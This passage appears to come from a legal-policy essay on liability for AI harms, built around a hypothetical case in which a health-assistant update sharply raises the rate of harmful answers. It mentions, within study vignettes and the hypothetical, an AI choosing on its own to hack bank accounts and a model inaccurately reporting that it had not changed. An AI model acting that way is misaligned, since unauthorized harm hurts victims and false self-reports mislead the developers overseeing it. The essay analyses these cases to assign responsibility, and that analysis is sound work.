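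The objection is stronger, and partly succeeds, where the law requires actual knowledge or intent, because a developer that never asks has less to fear from a prosecutor. The phrase "had reason to know" in the Hawley–Murphy bill would reduce this advantage in hacking cases. The European disclosure rules also favor a developer that kept no test records, because a court can order a company to hand over only the evidence it has. Hilbert's presumption of carelessness would address this problem better, since a developer without records could hardly show that it had taken care.

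Some evidence suggests that ordinary people do not excuse a developer for failing to look. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read short stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 74 and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI scored 47 and the user 87. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person scored 94 and the AI 25. Participants therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

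Another of their experiments, with 159 people, added the developer to the story. In one version, tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal and as blameworthy in one version as in the other. Adding the developer also lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI.

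This suggests that a jury might not reward deliberate ignorance, but the comparison has limitations. The user was a criminal in the first story and innocent in the second, which may have hidden a difference in how people judged the developer. The second story also stated that the missing tests could have predicted the failure, which the two sides would dispute in a real case. None of the stories involved an update or a model's report about itself.

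If lawmakers treated checking promptly after a warning as evidence of reasonable care, developers would have more reason to ask AI systems to report on themselves. A developer that asked, received a warning, checked it and found nothing would then be better protected than one that never asked.

### Dividing responsibility in an invented case

Suppose a developer supplies a health assistant to 50 clinics, each of which handles 20,000 conversations a month. An update raises the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 2,000, or from 10 a month to 500 across all the clinics. Before releasing the update, the developer tested it on 1,000 prompts and found no harmful answers. The developer also asked the model whether it had changed, and the answer was no. An overseer at each clinic reads 200 conversations a month.

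By the sampling formula used earlier for tests before release, the checks compare as follows:

| Check | Harmful answers expected from the new version | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer reads 200 conversations | 0.1 | 90% |
| The developer runs 1,000 prompts | 0.5 | 61% |
| The developer runs 20,000 prompts on each version | 10 | 0.005% |

These figures assume that the prompts resemble real conversations and that whoever checks the answers can recognise a harmful one. In the large comparison, the old version would give 0.2 harmful answers on average. If the developer investigates whenever the new version gives three or more, it will miss this change about 1 time in 360. If nothing has changed, it will raise a false alarm about 1 time in 870.

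**Fault.** The overseers did nothing wrong, because the job they were given would usually have shown them nothing. The developer did run a test, so the question is whether a careful developer would have run a bigger one. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

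Suppose 1 update in 20 causes a change this large. If a test with a 61% chance of missing the change finds nothing, the probability that the update caused one falls only from 5% to about 3%. If 1 harmful answer in 100 injures someone, and an injury costs $20,000 on average, the 490 additional harmful answers a month cause about $98,000 of damage. P × L is then 0.03 × $98,000, or about $2,900 for each month that the change goes unnoticed.

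The large comparison produces 40,000 answers. Generating and grading them automatically costs 2 cents each, or $800 in total. A grader that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000 would leave about 50 answers for a clinician to read, including the harmful ones, and that reading might cost another $800. B is therefore about $1,600, and the developer was careless. This conclusion depends on the assumptions, though. If only 1 harmful answer in 200 injured anyone, P × L would be about $1,500, and the comparison would be worth its cost only if the change might otherwise last longer than a month. The model's reassurance barely affects the calculation because it lowers P very little.

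**Strict liability.** An injured patient in the EU would not have to prove any of this. She would have to show that the health assistant is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and she probably could if it gives harmful advice once in 2,000 conversations. If the developer replied that the old version had sometimes given the same advice, she could answer that 98% of the new version's harmful answers would not have occurred without the update. The developer would be liable to her, and so would her clinic if it offered the assistant under its own name. The clinic could then try to recover the money from the developer.

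**Who could have known most cheaply.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The developer could run one comparison for $1,600. If all 50 clinics ran their own, they would spend $80,000 in total, and they might not be able to use the old version. Having people read more conversations would not be cheaper. Chris Painter, the president of METR, similarly warned senators in September 2026 that the speed and volume of agents often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

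But the overseers together read 10,000 conversations a month, so there was a 99% chance that at least one of them would see a harmful answer, and they would probably see about five in total. At a single clinic, each would look like an isolated mistake. The developer could have recognised the pattern if the clinics had reported these answers and it had counted them. It is therefore reasonable to ask the developer to announce updates and collect reports of harmful answers, and to ask the clinics to send those reports. A clinic that saw harmful advice and did not report it would share the blame for what followed.

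Hu and colleagues propose a formula for dividing responsibility in which a party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm minus what that probability would have been without the party's decisions. In this case, the probability of harmful advice in a conversation was 0.0005. Without the update it would have been 0.00001, so the developer's contribution is 0.00049. Without the clinic's decision to use the assistant it would have been zero, so the clinic's contribution is 0.0005. On causation alone, the two are almost equally responsible. The formula then gives no share to a party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. If that is true of the clinic, its share drops from about half to nothing. The result therefore depends largely on what each party could have known, and a yes-or-no test is too crude for a clinic that had, say, received one ambiguous complaint.

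All these approaches place most of the responsibility on the developer, mainly because the change was large. If the update had instead raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the developer would have needed about 1.2 million prompts for each version just for the difference to reach twice its standard error. At the same prices, that would cost almost $90,000, while the 10 additional harmful answers a month would do about $2,000 of damage. Skipping that test would not be careless. Strict liability might not help the patient either, because a court could decide that the new version was still as safe as people are entitled to expect. Even if the court decided otherwise, the chance that the update caused her injury would be only 50%.

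She would be just as badly hurt as a patient in the first case. Hilbert mentions vaccine compensation and pooled insurance as ways to handle claims when causation is uncertain. Keith reports that the panel at the Caucus discussion considered compulsory insurance modelled on the American law for nuclear power. According to his account, experts noted that the risk would be hard to price because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A compensation fund could pay her without deciding whether the old version would have given the same advice, but someone would still have to decide which injuries qualified.
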